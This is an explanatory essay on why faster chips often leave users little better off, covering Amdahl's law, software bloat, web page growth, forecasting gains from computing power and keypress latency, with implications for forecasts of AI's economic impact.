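# Why hardware gains often fail to reach end users, and what that means for forecasts of AI's impact

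## What does it mean for a faster machine to leave its user no better off?

Every month, finance departments close their company's books by reconciling accounts, correcting errors and producing the figures that managers rely on. Computers do much of the arithmetic. Between 2007 and 2022, the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that do its work, would have grown about 180-fold at the industry's usual pace of one doubling every two years, but the monthly close did not speed up. Ventana Research's *The Financial Close Measures CFO Effectiveness* (2012), which draws on the firm's own surveys, reports that 70% of companies finished the close within six business days in 2007 but only half did by 2012, while the average close lengthened from 5.2 days to 5.7. The share finishing within six days later partly recovered. Kugel, the analyst who leads these surveys, put it at 53% for 2015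 in one post, and at 60% for 2019 and 59% for 2022 in a later one, *Finance Research Reveals No Progress to a Shorter Close*. Survey samples vary, so a few points either way mean little, but nothing in the series suggests that the close became even twice as fast.

Engineers and economists have often seen one part of a system improve enormously while the person using the system notices little difference. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones points out that people today have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. This pattern now matters to forecasters because AI's abilities are growing very quickly, and it is unclear how much of that growth will reach offices, factories and national income, or when.

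### Moore's law, throughput and latency

Moore's law is an observation about manufacturing. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) reported that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year, and projected 65,000 per chip by 1975. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) projected that the pace would slow to one doubling every two years. Engineers have kept up that pace, but *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) reports that the cost of each transistor no longer falls in the newest generations of chips.

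Moore's law concerns how many transistors fit on a chip, and a chip's speed does not rise in proportion to that number. Larus (2008), in *Spending Moore's Dividend*, compared an Intel processor from 1974 with one from 2006. The later chip had more than 64,000 times as many transistors, but its clock, which sets the pace of its basic steps, ran only 1,465 times faster. From about 2004, manufacturers could no longer raise clock speeds as before without overheating the chip, and they used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip.

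Running several processors in parallel raises throughput, the amount of work a system completes per unit of time. It does much less to reduce latency, the time one request takes from start to visible result. Similarly, a laundrette that replaces one washing machine with ten can wash ten times as many loads at once, but a customer with a single load still waits forty minutes.

Patterson (2004), in *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing*, compared improvements in throughput and latency for processors, memory, networks and disks over 20 to 25 years. Throughput improved by a factor of 120 to 2,200, but latency by a factor of only 4 to 20. A 1983 disk delivered 0.6 megabytes per second after an initial wait of 48.3 milliseconds, while a 2003 disk delivered 86 megabytes per second after 5.7 milliseconds. Reading a one-megabyte file therefore became about 99 times faster, but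 reading a one-kilobyte record became only about nine times faster, because nearly all the time goes on the initial wait. How much users gained from the new disk depended on how much data they read at a time.

Patterson gives several reasons for the gap. More transistors and connections let more data move at once, but signals have relatively further to travel on a larger chip, and the speed of light sets a minimum delay between distant computers. Queues also widen the gap, since a line of waiting requests keeps a machine busy but makes each request slower. Much of what people notice at a screen, such as the pause between pressing a key and seeing the letter, is latency.

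### From the chip to the economy

Several steps lie between a better chip and a richer country. The chip speeds up a program, which helps somebody finish a task. Finished tasks make up an organisation's output, and the output of all organisations makes up the economy's. An improvement at the start of this chain can fail to reach the end because something along the way absorbs, delays or caps it.

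An absorbed gain is an improvement that added demands use up before it reaches the user. Web pages on mobile phones are an example. *Is The Web Getting Slower?* (Zeunert, 2020) estimates that an average American mobile connection needed 1.7 seconds in 2013 to download a file the size of the typical page. By 2020 the typical page was more than four times as large. Downloading it would have taken 4.4 seconds over the 2013 connection and took 0.9 seconds over the 2020 one. The connection had become almost five times faster at this job, but the user's wait had not quite halved. Zeunert uses these estimates, which leave out processing time on the phone, to reject the common complaint that the web got slower. Similar complaints go back a long way and include Wirth's law, the saying that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster. An absorbed gain is not necessarily wasted, since some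 of the added data is useful to the reader.

A delayed gain reaches the user only after other things have changed. Electric power is the standard example. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, recounts that factory productivity improved little for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The large gains came once owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

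A gain is capped when it is limited by a part of the task that the improvement does not affect. If a report needs a director's signature and the director is away until Thursday, a faster computer will not get the report out on Wednesday.

It can be hard to tell from outside which of the three is at work, as with the monthly close. Absorption is the weakest explanation there. About half of the companies that Ventana Research surveyed in 2012 said that economic and regulatory events had added to the work, but only a third of those also reported a longer close. The evidence for delay is stronger. In the same survey, 40% of companies had automated none of the process, and 43% of the most automated companies finished within four business days, compared with 16% of those with little or no automation. There are also signs of a cap. CFO Dive's *Data bottlenecks stall CFOs' push for faster month-end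 close* describes a survey by the software vendor LiveFlow in which nearly eight in ten finance professionals blamed late closes on waiting for data from other systems or departments.

Kugel found that companies of similar size, industry and location differ widely in how long they take to close their books, which suggests that most of the missing gain is delayed and that a slow company could still achieve it. But a well-run department may both automate more and close sooner for reasons that have little to do with the software, and in 2012 Kugel himself attributed the differences to good management.

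### Amdahl's law

An exact formula for how much speeding up part of a machine can speed up the whole goes back to Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer designer who was arguing against the idea that the future lay in linking many processors together. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions a computer executed were "housekeeping", the moving and arranging of data, which seemed to have to happen in sequence. A specialised machine might halve the housekeeping but was unlikely to cut it to a third. That overhead alone would limit the whole machine to five to seven times its sequential speed, however many processors shared the rest of the work.

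Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the argument takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose a job takes time T, and an improvement speeds up a share p of that time by a factor s. The improved part used to take pT and now takes pT/s. The rest still takes (1−p)T. The new total is T × ((1−p) + p/s), and dividing the old time by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1−p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1−p). No improvement to the fast part can take it further.

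If a new tool speeds up six hours of a ten-hour job tenfold, those six hours become 36 minutes and the whole job takes 4.6 hours, which is 2.2 times faster. A hundredfold speed-up would reduce the job to just under 4.1 hours, and an instantaneous tool would reduce it to four, so speeding up those six hours can never make the job more than 2.5 times faster. Halving the other four hours while keeping the tenfold tool would reduce the job to 2.6 hours, nearly four times faster than at the start. After the first large improvement, most of the remaining time is usually in the part that was not sped up.

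The same arithmetic applies to work with AI. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, gives an illustrative example from chip design in which AI speeds up work that takes 20% of the time by a factor of 20. The whole process becomes 1.235 times faster, and no further speedup of that work could make it more than 1.25 times faster. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, has reported accelerations of up to 50 times in one selected stage, but Wang cautions that such figures do not mean the time to deliver a chip falls by the same factor. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to office work in general, with AI agents in place of processors and human judgement as the part that cannot be divided among them.

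The formula's limit holds only if the split between the fast and slow parts stays fixed, an assumption that *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) considers out of date even for computer hardware. As Wang notes, the share of work that AI speeds up can also grow, which raises the limit. If the tool in the ten-hour example came to cover nine of the ten hours, the maximum speedup would rise from 2.5 times to 10 times. A limit that holds this year may therefore only delay larger gains.

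The formula also assumes that the job stays the same size. Gustafson's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* contrasts with Amdahl's, describes what happens when people use the extra speed to do more work instead of finishing sooner. A worker who still spends six hours with the tenfold tool and four hours on everything else gets through what used to take 64 hours, a gain of 6.4 times. The gain is real if somebody wants ten times as much of the routine part and the extra output does not need ten times as much checking. Both conditions are doubtful for many office tasks. For example, a company needs only one set of accounts each month, however quickly it can prepare them.

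### What the difference does to a forecast

Suppose a tool doubles in speed every year. The table shows how much faster its user's work becomes under four hypothetical conditions: no obstacles, demands that grow by 40% a year, a user who is always five years behind, and a tool that speeds up only 60% of the job.

| | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the way | 2 times | 32 times | 1,024 times |
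| Absorbed | 1.4 times | 6 times | 35 times |
| Delayed | no change | no change | 32 times |
| Capped | 1.4 times | 2.4 times | 2.5 times |

Absorption slows the user's gains, so in this example the user's speed doubles about every two years instead of every year. A delay shifts the whole curve later without changing its shape. A cap limits the size of the gain, so after a few years further progress in the tool hardly matters to this user. After one year the absorbed and capped cases look the same, and after five years a forecaster who watched only the delayed user would conclude that the tool was useless. Early results for users are therefore a poor guide to later ones unless the forecaster knows why they are small.

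### Capability, adoption and diffusion

For AI, the chain starts with capability, which is what a model can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption is when a person or organisation starts using the technology, and the depth of adoption is how much of their work relies on it. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through an economy, in both the number of users and the depth of their use.

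The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much they use it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but the technology assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Similarly, about 80% of respondents in LiveFlow's survey of finance departments used AI to draft text, but only 23% relied on AI features inside their finance systems, where the slow work of the close takes place (CFO Dive). Deeper use is associated with a faster close. *FloQast study finds AI leaders close books two days faster* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a survey by the software company FloQast in which teams with the most advanced use of AI finished in 6.7 days and beginners in 8.7. FloQast and LiveFlow both sell software for this work, and the two-day difference has the same weakness as Kugel's comparisons, since better-run teams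 may adopt AI sooner.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI affects the economy only once people have built its capabilities into products and those products have spread, and they expect that to take decades. Many people who build AI expect large effects within years. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to bottlenecks. Economists think the slow, essential parts of production, or weak links, seriously limit growth, and some of their models project output only 4% higher by 2040.

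The computer is the obvious precedent for AI. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) asks what a reader in 1970 would have predicted on learning that computing power would become 100 million times cheaper within half a century. Few would have guessed that American income per person would keep growing at about 2% a year, as it had since 1870. But computers left people to decide what to compute. AI may take over some of those decisions, which would raise the share of the work that is sped up, a share Amdahl's formula holds fixed. The record of earlier machines therefore can't be applied directly to AI, and it is an open question how much we can learn from it about how soon AI's capability will have an impact.

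## Where did the extra computing power go, and what did users get for it?

Around 1970 a programmer could write a text editor that ran in 8,000 bytes of memory, about as much as three pages of plain text take up. By 1995 editors needed a hundred times as much. Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss computer scientist who designed the programming language Pascal, argued in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995) that users had received little in return. Even with windows, menus and icons, he argued, an editor still inserted, deleted and moved text, and an operating system still managed memory, disk space and processor time.

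Engineers use the term "software bloat" for growth in a program's use of memory and processing beyond what its added usefulness requires. Applying the term requires a judgement about usefulness, and people who disagree about the missing hardware gains mostly disagree about that judgement.

The same article gave Wirth's law its name, although Wirth credited the saying to another computer scientist, Reiser, and offered it partly as a joke that nobody could prove or refute. Taken literally, the law implies that people wait longer every year for the same task, but Wirth gave no timings to support that. His software figures concern memory, and he accepted that hardware a thousand times faster had kept the larger programs usable.

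### Wirth's causes and Wirth's remedy

Wirth blamed time pressure above all. The vendor that reaches the market first usually beats a rival with a better design, so engineers add quick fixes to a program when they should simplify it. Vendors also build almost any feature customers request into a single product, so each customer pays for all the features but uses very few. Wirth suspected that vendors also had a commercial motive for complexity, because a customer who has fully mastered a product stops paying for support. He was also unhappy that programmers were moving to C, a language that lets many mistakes go unnoticed.

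To show that there was another way, Wirth and his colleague Jürg Gutknecht wrote Oberon, a complete system for workstations, between 1986 and 1989. It took about five person-years. Oberon had a file system, a window manager, networking, text and graphics editors, and a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. Its core, including the text editor and the compiler, occupied less than 200 kilobytes.

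Oberon stayed small because its parts shared their basic operations. An e-mail module, for example, only had to send, receive, list and delete messages, since the core's editor already handled any text on the screen. The system loaded a module when somebody first used it and never kept two copies in memory.

Oberon shows that two skilled people could build a useful system with a fraction of the usual resources. It is weaker evidence that buyers of commercial software could have had the same. The basic system displayed only text, and its users had chosen it, whereas a mass-market vendor has to please people who want different things. Even Wirth evidently thought some growth was worthwhile, since Oberon was larger than the programs he remembered from 1970. By his figures, an editor, an operating system and a compiler from that period would together have fitted into 48 kilobytes, about a quarter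 of the space allowed for Oberon's core.

### An account from inside Microsoft

In 2008 Larus, a researcher at Microsoft, tried to trace how three decades of faster processors had been used by software. On a standard set of test programs, an Intel processor from July 2006 was 661 times faster than one from October 1985. Larus says this took about ten years, but the dates are nearly 21 years apart, so speed doubled roughly every 2.2 years.

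Larus describes a cycle in which faster processors let vendors add features, which require more code and larger teams. Large teams need programming languages and ready-made libraries that hide the details of the machine, so people can build on each other's work without understanding all of it. The resulting programs run more slowly, which creates demand for faster processors.

Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's technology chief in the late 1990s, had put a similar idea into four laws. The first is that software is a gas, which expands to fill its container. The second is that it grows until Moore's law limits it. The third is that its growth makes Moore's law possible, because people buy new machines to run it. The fourth is that nobody can ever have enough, since there will always be new applications and new users. As evidence, Myhrvold cited counts of code in which the operating system Windows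 NT was growing by 34% a year and web browsers by 221%.

Larus found that the laws held only partly in later years. The Windows code had quadrupled in length in the two years or so between Windows 3.1 and Windows 95, but Microsoft could not keep up that pace without hiring programmers at the same rate. Windows Vista had only 46% more lines of code than Windows XP, its predecessor from five years earlier. Meanwhile, the minimum hardware Microsoft recommended for Windows kept improving as fast as transistor counts rose, and the recommended disk space grew even faster.

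Recommended minimums are an imperfect guide to what software needs. According to Larus, developers wanted to raise them, while marketers wanted to keep them low to reach more buyers. A compromise would tend to follow the machines customers already owned rather than what the software required. Still, if Windows needed so much more hardware without containing much more code, each line must have made the computer do more work.

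Some of that work is visible on the screen. The first IBM PC displayed 25 lines of 80 characters and needed 4 kilobytes of video memory. A cheap computer in 2008 displayed 1,280 by 1,024 dots in full colour, which takes about 1,300 times as much data per screen, even when the screen shows only text. Larus wrote the paper in Microsoft Word, which checked spelling and grammar in the background, and admitted that he missed those features in programs that lacked them.

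Other work is hidden in the layers between the programmer and the machine. Larus cites a study of a sample business application from IBM, in which converting a single date from one format to another took 268 calls from one piece of code to the next and created 70 objects in memory. In a test of his own, Larus wrote the traditional beginner's program, which prints "Hello World", in both C and C#, a newer language that manages memory automatically and prevents many errors. The C# version occupied 4.7 to 5.2 times as much memory. The extra amounted to about 5 megabytes, most of it a fixed cost of starting the language's support system, so the ratio would be much smaller for a large program. (C, which Wirth had blamed for bloat, was by now the lean option.)

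Protection against errors and attacks took surprisingly little computing power where somebody had measured it. In Singularity, an experimental Microsoft operating system, checking that programs stayed within their allotted memory added about 4.5% to running time. Larus treats this as only a hint of the overhead of security, which also includes more careful handling of incoming data.

Old features stay because somebody uses them. Larus repeats a report that any one person uses perhaps 10% of what Microsoft Office can do, while all customers together use all of it. Wirth had also observed that customers use few of the features they pay for, and concluded that vendors should sell a small core with optional extensions. If the Office report is right, that is harder to do because no small core would suit everyone, but software could still load the other features only on demand, as Oberon did.

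### Why developers spend the headroom

In the 1970s Bill Gates shortened a prompt in a version of the Basic language from "READY" to "OK" to save a few bytes. Few developers would now consider such a change, and Larus thinks they are right not to. Developers normally tune a program until it runs acceptably on customers' machines, and then stop. Even if another month's work would double the program's speed, few customers would notice, and the vendor would ship a month late.

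Suppose a program takes half a second to open a document, and customers find that acceptable. New machines cut the time to a quarter of a second. The developers can keep that speed, or they can add a feature and use a more convenient library, which brings the time back to half a second. Customers would complain about a full second but rarely ask for a quarter of a second, so developers use the extra computing power to add features and save themselves time. This is sensible for each release, but over many releases it uses up most of the hardware gain.

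A company has more reason to make its software efficient when it also pays for the hardware that runs it. A company that sells software pays its programmers, but its customers buy the computers and wait when programs are slow. Google and Amazon run their own software in enormous data centres, and Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher, notes in MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* that small improvements in efficiency save them a lot of money.

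Small losses in efficiency also compound. MIT CSAIL gives the example of a developer who needs a program that recognises the spoken words "yes" and "no", and who adapts an existing program that recognises a large vocabulary. If reusing code in this way is 80% as efficient as writing a program for the purpose, the loss from doing it once is modest, but after twenty layers of reuse the efficiency falls to 0.8^20, or a little over 1%. No single developer made a bad choice, and in a large team nobody is responsible for the combined loss.

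### How much faster could the software be?

The best-known estimate of software inefficiency comes from Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020). In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, they argued that as transistors stopped shrinking, future gains would have to come from software, algorithms and chip design. Their example is matrix multiplication, a basic operation in scientific computing and machine learning that combines two grids of numbers into a third. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, they found a 47-fold gain from translating a simple program from Python, a popular and convenient language, into C, and a 62,806-fold gain after further tuning.

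An earlier version of the experiment shows where such a number comes from. Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 grids of numbers on a rented server with 18 processor cores. This takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations.

| Version of the program | Running time in seconds | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loops in Python | 21,042 | |
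| The same loops in Java | 2,387 | 8.8 times |
| The same loops in C | 1,156 | 2.1 times |
| Loops reordered to suit the memory | 178 | 6.5 times |
| Compiler set to optimise the code | 55 | 3.3 times |
| All 18 cores at work | 3.0 | 18 times |
| Four further rounds of tuning | 0.39 | 7.8 times |

The whole job's running time fell from almost six hours to less than half a second, making it about 53,000 times faster. Python is slow here because it interprets each instruction every time it runs, whereas a compiler translates C into machine instructions in advance. But switching languages accounts for only an 18-fold speedup. Reordering the loops keeps the arithmetic the same but lets the processor read adjacent numbers in memory instead of jumping thousands of places at every step. The final rounds of changes keep data in the small, fast memory close to the processor and use special circuits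 that perform several calculations at once.

Manufacturers added cores and special circuits, but ordinary code left them idle. Much of the gap is therefore a gain that the simple program never got, rather than one that was absorbed.

Leiserson warned students not to expect similar results elsewhere, and a gap of 60,000 times is unusual for several reasons. Matrix multiplication is almost pure arithmetic, and it divides neatly among processors. Most programs spend part of their time waiting for a disk, a network or a person, and by Amdahl's law, tuning the arithmetic would not shorten that part. The starting point is also artificial, because programmers who need to multiply large matrices in Python normally call a library that specialists have already tuned. Intel's own library did the job in 0.41 seconds. The computer scientist Emery Berger, writing for SIGARCH, a society for computer architects,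 agrees that libraries written in C solve much of Python's speed problem. Applications are still slow when their main logic is in Python itself.

Gaps between languages are much smaller on more ordinary tests. Coding Horror's *The Day Performance Didn't Matter Any More* reproduces a 2004 comparison that covered arithmetic, trigonometry, and reading and writing files. Compared with C++, a close relative of C, C# took about 1.3 times as long, the better of two Java versions about twice as long, and Python 34 times as long. The test was not very practical, by the blog's own account, but its results are probably closer to everyday experience than those of a matrix benchmark.

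Companies can also recover some of the lost performance when they care enough. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, belongs to the same slow family of languages as Python, but Google, Microsoft and Mozilla put millions of hours of work into making it fast, by SIGARCH's estimate. Hardly any other software gets that much work, although AI tools that rewrite programs may reduce the work needed.

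### The growth of web pages

The web offers a continuous record of software growth because anyone can measure how much data a page sends. The median home page on mobile phones about tripled in size, from 845 kilobytes in July 2015 to 2.56 megabytes in July 2025, according to Web Almanac's *Page Weight*, an annual survey of millions of sites. The desktop version roughly doubled over the same decade, to 2.86 megabytes.

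Tripling in ten years is slow compared with Moore's law, which would multiply the number of transistors on a chip by 32 in that time. Going by Zeunert's estimates for mobile connections, faster networks more than made up for heavier pages. But some users gained less than the average. Web Almanac points out that heavy pages are hardest on people with cheap phones, slow connections or expensive data.

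On the median mobile home page in 2025, the HTML file, which holds the text and structure, was 22 kilobytes, less than 1% of the page's total size. Images took up 911 kilobytes and JavaScript 632. JavaScript slows a phone more than the same amount of image data because the phone has to translate and run it, which can freeze the screen of a cheap phone for several seconds.

When Web Almanac tested mobile pages, the median page contained 251 kilobytes of JavaScript that went unused. This figure measures the code after the browser has unpacked it. On Amazon's British site, unpacked code is about four times larger than what travels over the network. If that ratio is typical, around a tenth of the median page's JavaScript went unused. The rest includes code for advertising and tracking visitors, which mainly benefits the publisher, although it also helps to pay for pages that people read for free.

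### Was the gain wasted?

Wirth was right that much of the growth in computing power did not make existing tasks faster, but users could still benefit from it in other ways. Leiserson points out that programmers can trade performance for other things people want, such as reliability, compatibility with older files, or ease of use. The safety checks that slow programs least are probably the clearest example of a worthwhile trade. At the pace in Larus's figures, a 4.5% slowdown cancels out about seven weeks of hardware progress, which is very little to give up for ruling out a whole class of errors.

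Cheaper development is harder to value because the benefit reaches users indirectly. A team that spends less time on tuning can finish sooner, charge less or write programs that would otherwise not exist. Larus argues that nobody could have built today's systems with the handcrafted methods that small machines required. Oberon is a partial counterexample, but two experts wrote it for fairly expert users, which is an easier task than a company with millions of customers faces. Nobody has established how much of the saving companies passed on to users.

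Statisticians face a similar problem when they measure the price of computers. In 1977 Apple sold a computer with 48 kilobytes of memory and a 1 MHz clock for $1,395, and in 2004 it sold one with 256 megabytes and a 1.8 GHz clock for $1,499 (examples from Leiserson's lecture). The price hardly changed, but the later buyer got a far more powerful computer. Statisticians try to account for this with a quality-adjusted price index, which estimates what the same performance would have cost in each year. Measured by clock speed alone, the price fell by more than 99.9%.

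An index of this kind measures a machine's speed on the day of purchase, so it doesn't change if the next version of the operating system uses up half of that speed. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, add that adjusting official prices by a standard speed test assumes computing power is worth the same whatever people do with it. The index overstates the benefit for an office worker whose software needed more computing power as machines got faster, but it may understate the benefit for someone who can now edit films at home, which a 1977 Apple couldn't do at any price.

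Free services create an error in the other direction. When people pay nothing for a service, its price doesn't show how much they value it, and national output includes little of the benefit. For example, Thompson and colleagues cite estimates that 96% of Americans rely on weather forecasts from the US agency NOAA, often through an app or a television channel, and that forecasts are worth about $31.5 billion a year to the country. That figure covers all weather forecasting, and better computers account for only part of it.

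### Where ten times the computing buys one step forward

Weather forecasting is useful for another reason, which is that its results come with a score. In 1972 NOAA's temperature forecasts for three days ahead were wrong by 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit on average. By 2017 the average error was 3.0 degrees. Thompson and colleagues compared this record with the power of the agency's computers and found a close fit to a simple rule:

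error = constant − 0.33 × log₁₀(computing power)

Each tenfold increase in computing power raises the logarithm by one and so removes a third of a degree of error. NOAA's computing power grew by about 50% a year, or tenfold roughly every six years. Over 45 years that comes to an improvement of about 2.6 degrees, close to the 2.8 degrees that forecasters achieved.

In weather forecasting and chess, the computation needed grows much faster than the detail of the forecast or the number of moves the program looks ahead. A forecasting program divides the atmosphere into blocks and calculates how each affects its neighbours. Halving the length, width and height of the blocks produces eight times as many. In chess, if each player has ten possible moves each turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million.

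Thompson and colleagues found that an exponential increase in computing power produced a roughly linear improvement in all five fields they studied. A tenfold increase added 242 points to a chess program's rating, enough for the stronger program to win about 80% of the available game points against the weaker one. It added 246 rating points in the board game Go and 6.7 points out of 100 in predicting the shapes of proteins. At the oil company BP, it raised the share of exploratory offshore wells that struck oil or gas by 43 percentage points.

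The growing difficulty of finding oil also absorbed gains from BP's computing power. Companies drill the easy places first, so with the same computing power BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year. BP's computing power grew by about 70% a year, which on these estimates added only ten points, enough to slow the decline but not stop it.

Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. The protein result rests on five data points, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers the researchers checked reported how much computing power they used. The oil result comes from one company, after the researchers dropped three others for lack of reliable data. The weather record is long and consistent, and NOAA also tests the effect directly, for example by letting a program run for two hours instead of one to see what a machine twice as fast would achieve.

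It is harder to say how much of the progress is due to hardware. Thompson and colleagues report that computing power accounts for 49% to 94% of the variation in results, and 88% in chess. But programmers were improving their methods in the same years, and some of the progress statistically attributed to hardware could easily be due to those improvements. The paper cites a study in which a modern chess program, running on an ordinary 1994 PC, would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM needed a specialised supercomputer to reach that level in the 1990s. Better software must therefore have contributed much more to chess than the remaining 12%.

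In these five fields, the extra computing power did improve users' results, but slowly. A forecaster who knew only how fast computers were improving would have expected much larger gains. The fields are not typical of computing, because the computers' owners wanted better results badly enough to spend heavily on hardware. More computing power would not steadily improve an office worker's word processor the way it reduces forecast error.

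### How much of the loss can anyone measure?

No one tracked how the extra computing power was divided among different uses at the time. Larus says the shares are difficult to quantify because a new release changes features, languages and internal structure all at once.

People have measured a few sources of slowdown separately, and these can be compared with the 661-fold gain, which took nearly 21 years. A program that takes 1.3 times as long because it is written in C# instead of C++ loses about eleven months of that progress. One that takes 34 times as long because it is in plain Python loses more than eleven years, over half of the total. The choice of language could therefore explain almost none of the loss or most of it, depending on the program. Windows and Office were mainly written in the faster languages, so new features, and the layers of code that support them, probably account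 for the largest share of the loss in those products. Larus was sure that they had used up a substantial part of the gain but could not say how much.

Running old and new programs on both old and new machines would separate the effects of hardware and software. Researchers have done this for chess. Old programs play much better on modern hardware, and modern programs play well on old hardware, so better software added to the hardware gain rather than reducing it. The method works because every chess program has the same aim, and a rating measures how well it does. Two versions of Word released twenty years apart do different things for their users, and no single score covers both. Only narrow comparisons are possible, such as how long each takes to show a letter after a keypress.

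## Why do computers often respond no faster than they did in the 1980s?

A letter appeared on the screen of an Apple IIe, a home computer from 1983, about 30 milliseconds after its key began to move. The delay was 200 milliseconds on a PowerSpec G405, a 2017 desktop running Windows on one of the fastest processors then on sale. The newer processor had more than 500,000 times as many transistors, and its clock ran 4,200 times faster. *Computer latency: 1977-2017* (Luu, 2017) reports these measurements, which a programmer took to check a feeling that modern computers were slower than older ones.

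Luu filmed each machine at 240 frames a second and measured the time from when the key first moved until the screen finished changing. Luu then retested the machines that responded in under 40 milliseconds, filming them at 1,000 frames a second. Each computer ran its standard terminal, a plain window for typing commands, as close as possible to its factory settings because hardly anyone changes them.

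| Computer | Year | Keypress to letter, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Apple IIe | 1983 | 30 |
| Commodore PET 4016 | 1977 | 60 |
| iMac G4, older operating system (OS 9) | 2002 | 70 |
| ThinkPad 13 with ChromeOS | 2017 | 70 |
| PowerSpec G405 with Linux and a 60 Hz display | 2017 | 90 |
| MacBook Pro | 2014 | 100 |
| iMac G4, newer operating system (OS X) | 2002 | 120 |
| NeXT Cube | 1988 | 150 |
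| PowerSpec G405 with Windows | 2017 | 200 |
| Symbolics 3620 | 1986 | 300 |

This is a small sample of machines that one person happened to find or could borrow. Luu rounded the results to the nearest 10 milliseconds and warned against treating differences of that size as meaningful. The choice of terminal could easily account for 20 or 30 milliseconds. The slowest machine in the table dates from 1986, so not every 1980s computer was quick. The 200-millisecond result is an extreme case, because the PowerSpec's built-in graphics refreshed the screen only 30 times a second. With Linux, adding a cheap graphics card that doubled this rate cut the delay from 170 milliseconds to 90. It is safer to say that simple home computers from around 1980 took 30 to 60 milliseconds, and that most ordinary computers in the 2010s took longer.

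Jan Borchers, a computer scientist in Germany, found a similar gap with a joystick. RWTH Aachen's *Latency in Interactive Computing Systems* reports a delay of 0 to 20 milliseconds for Borchers's ZX Spectrum, a home computer from 1982, and about 100 to 200 milliseconds for a modern system. One badly designed chip in the new joystick added up to 100 milliseconds, so the result is a poor guide to modern computers in general. But the modern displays Borchers tested added another 40 to 80 milliseconds, while the old television added only the wait for its next picture.

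### Following one keypress

The first delay is in the keyboard. A key has to travel before its switch closes, which can easily take 10 milliseconds. To save money, manufacturers wire the keys in a grid instead of giving each key its own wire, and a small processor checks the grid, often only 100 to 200 times a second. The contacts in a switch also bounce when they meet, so some keyboards check twice more before they accept the press. At 167 checks a second, three checks take 18 milliseconds. The Apple IIe used a simpler chip that did all of this checking in less than 9 milliseconds. A basic modern keyboard must then wait to send its data, because the computer collects it over USB only about every 8 milliseconds.

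The 21 keyboards tested in *Keyboard latency* took between 15 and 60 milliseconds to deliver a keypress to the computer. The median was 30 milliseconds, as long as the Apple IIe took to register a keypress and show the result on screen. Most of this delay is avoidable. For example, a keyboard can accept a press at the first contact instead of waiting for the contacts to stop bouncing.

The signal then goes through the operating system. Luu quotes a former Apple engineer, Andy Matuschak, who described this stage on Apple's phones but warned that his account was from memory and out of date. One program receives the touch, works out which app it is for and passes it on. The app finishes whatever it was doing, handles the touch and sends the resulting changes to another program, which draws the screen. At each handoff, the processor may be busy with something else. Matuschak put the actual work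 at a few milliseconds of processor time. Most of the delay came from the handoffs, from programs waiting for each other to release shared data, and from stages that run on separate timetables.

On the Apple IIe, one simple program read the key and wrote the letter into the display's memory, with almost no handoffs. The extra layers of software in modern systems add delay, but they let many programs share a machine.

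Several parts of a computer act only at fixed intervals, and because their schedules are not coordinated, an input may have to wait at each one. The research lab Ink & Switch calls this "cycle stacking" in *Slow Software*. If a touchscreen checks for fingers, a graphics chip draws and a display refreshes 60 times a second each, the three waits add up to about 25 milliseconds on average and as many as 50. Hardware that finishes each step faster does not shorten these waits if the intervals stay the same.

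Developers can now see these gaps directly. *Testing Keyboard Input Latency* (2026), from the project behind GNOME, a widely used Linux desktop, introduces a small program that sends an artificial keypress and records what the computer does until the keypress reaches an application. The program's developer recommends it especially for showing "how much time was empty between things that matter".

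### How much of the delay is waiting for the screen?

A computer draws the screen as a series of complete pictures, or frames. While the display shows one frame, others may already be waiting in memory, which keeps movement smooth if the computer is late drawing the next one. A newly typed letter can appear only in a frame that the computer has not yet drawn, so the display must show the waiting frames first.

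Luu worked out the length of this queue by running one gaming computer at several refresh rates. At 24 refreshes a second (24 Hz) the letter took 140 milliseconds to appear, and at 165 it took 50, a difference of 90. If the letter had only needed to wait for the next refresh, it would have waited half a frame on average. That is 20.8 milliseconds at 24 Hz and 3 at 165 Hz, a difference of only 18. The other 72 milliseconds are about twice the difference in length between the two frames, which is 35.6 milliseconds. The letter must therefore also have waited for two complete frames, making about 2.5 in all:

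latency = 36 milliseconds + 2.5 × length of one frame

At 24 Hz a frame lasts 41.7 milliseconds, so waiting for 2.5 frames took 104 of the 140 milliseconds. The other 36 would remain even with an infinitely fast screen. Because the formula was set using the slowest screen, it can be checked against the others.

| Refresh rate | Length of one frame | Waiting for frames | Formula's total | Measured total |
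|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Hz | 41.7 ms | 104 ms | 140 ms | 140 ms |
| 60 Hz | 16.7 ms | 42 ms | 78 ms | 80 ms |
| 120 Hz | 8.3 ms | 21 ms | 57 ms | 60 ms |
| 165 Hz | 6.1 ms | 15 ms | 51 ms | 50 ms |

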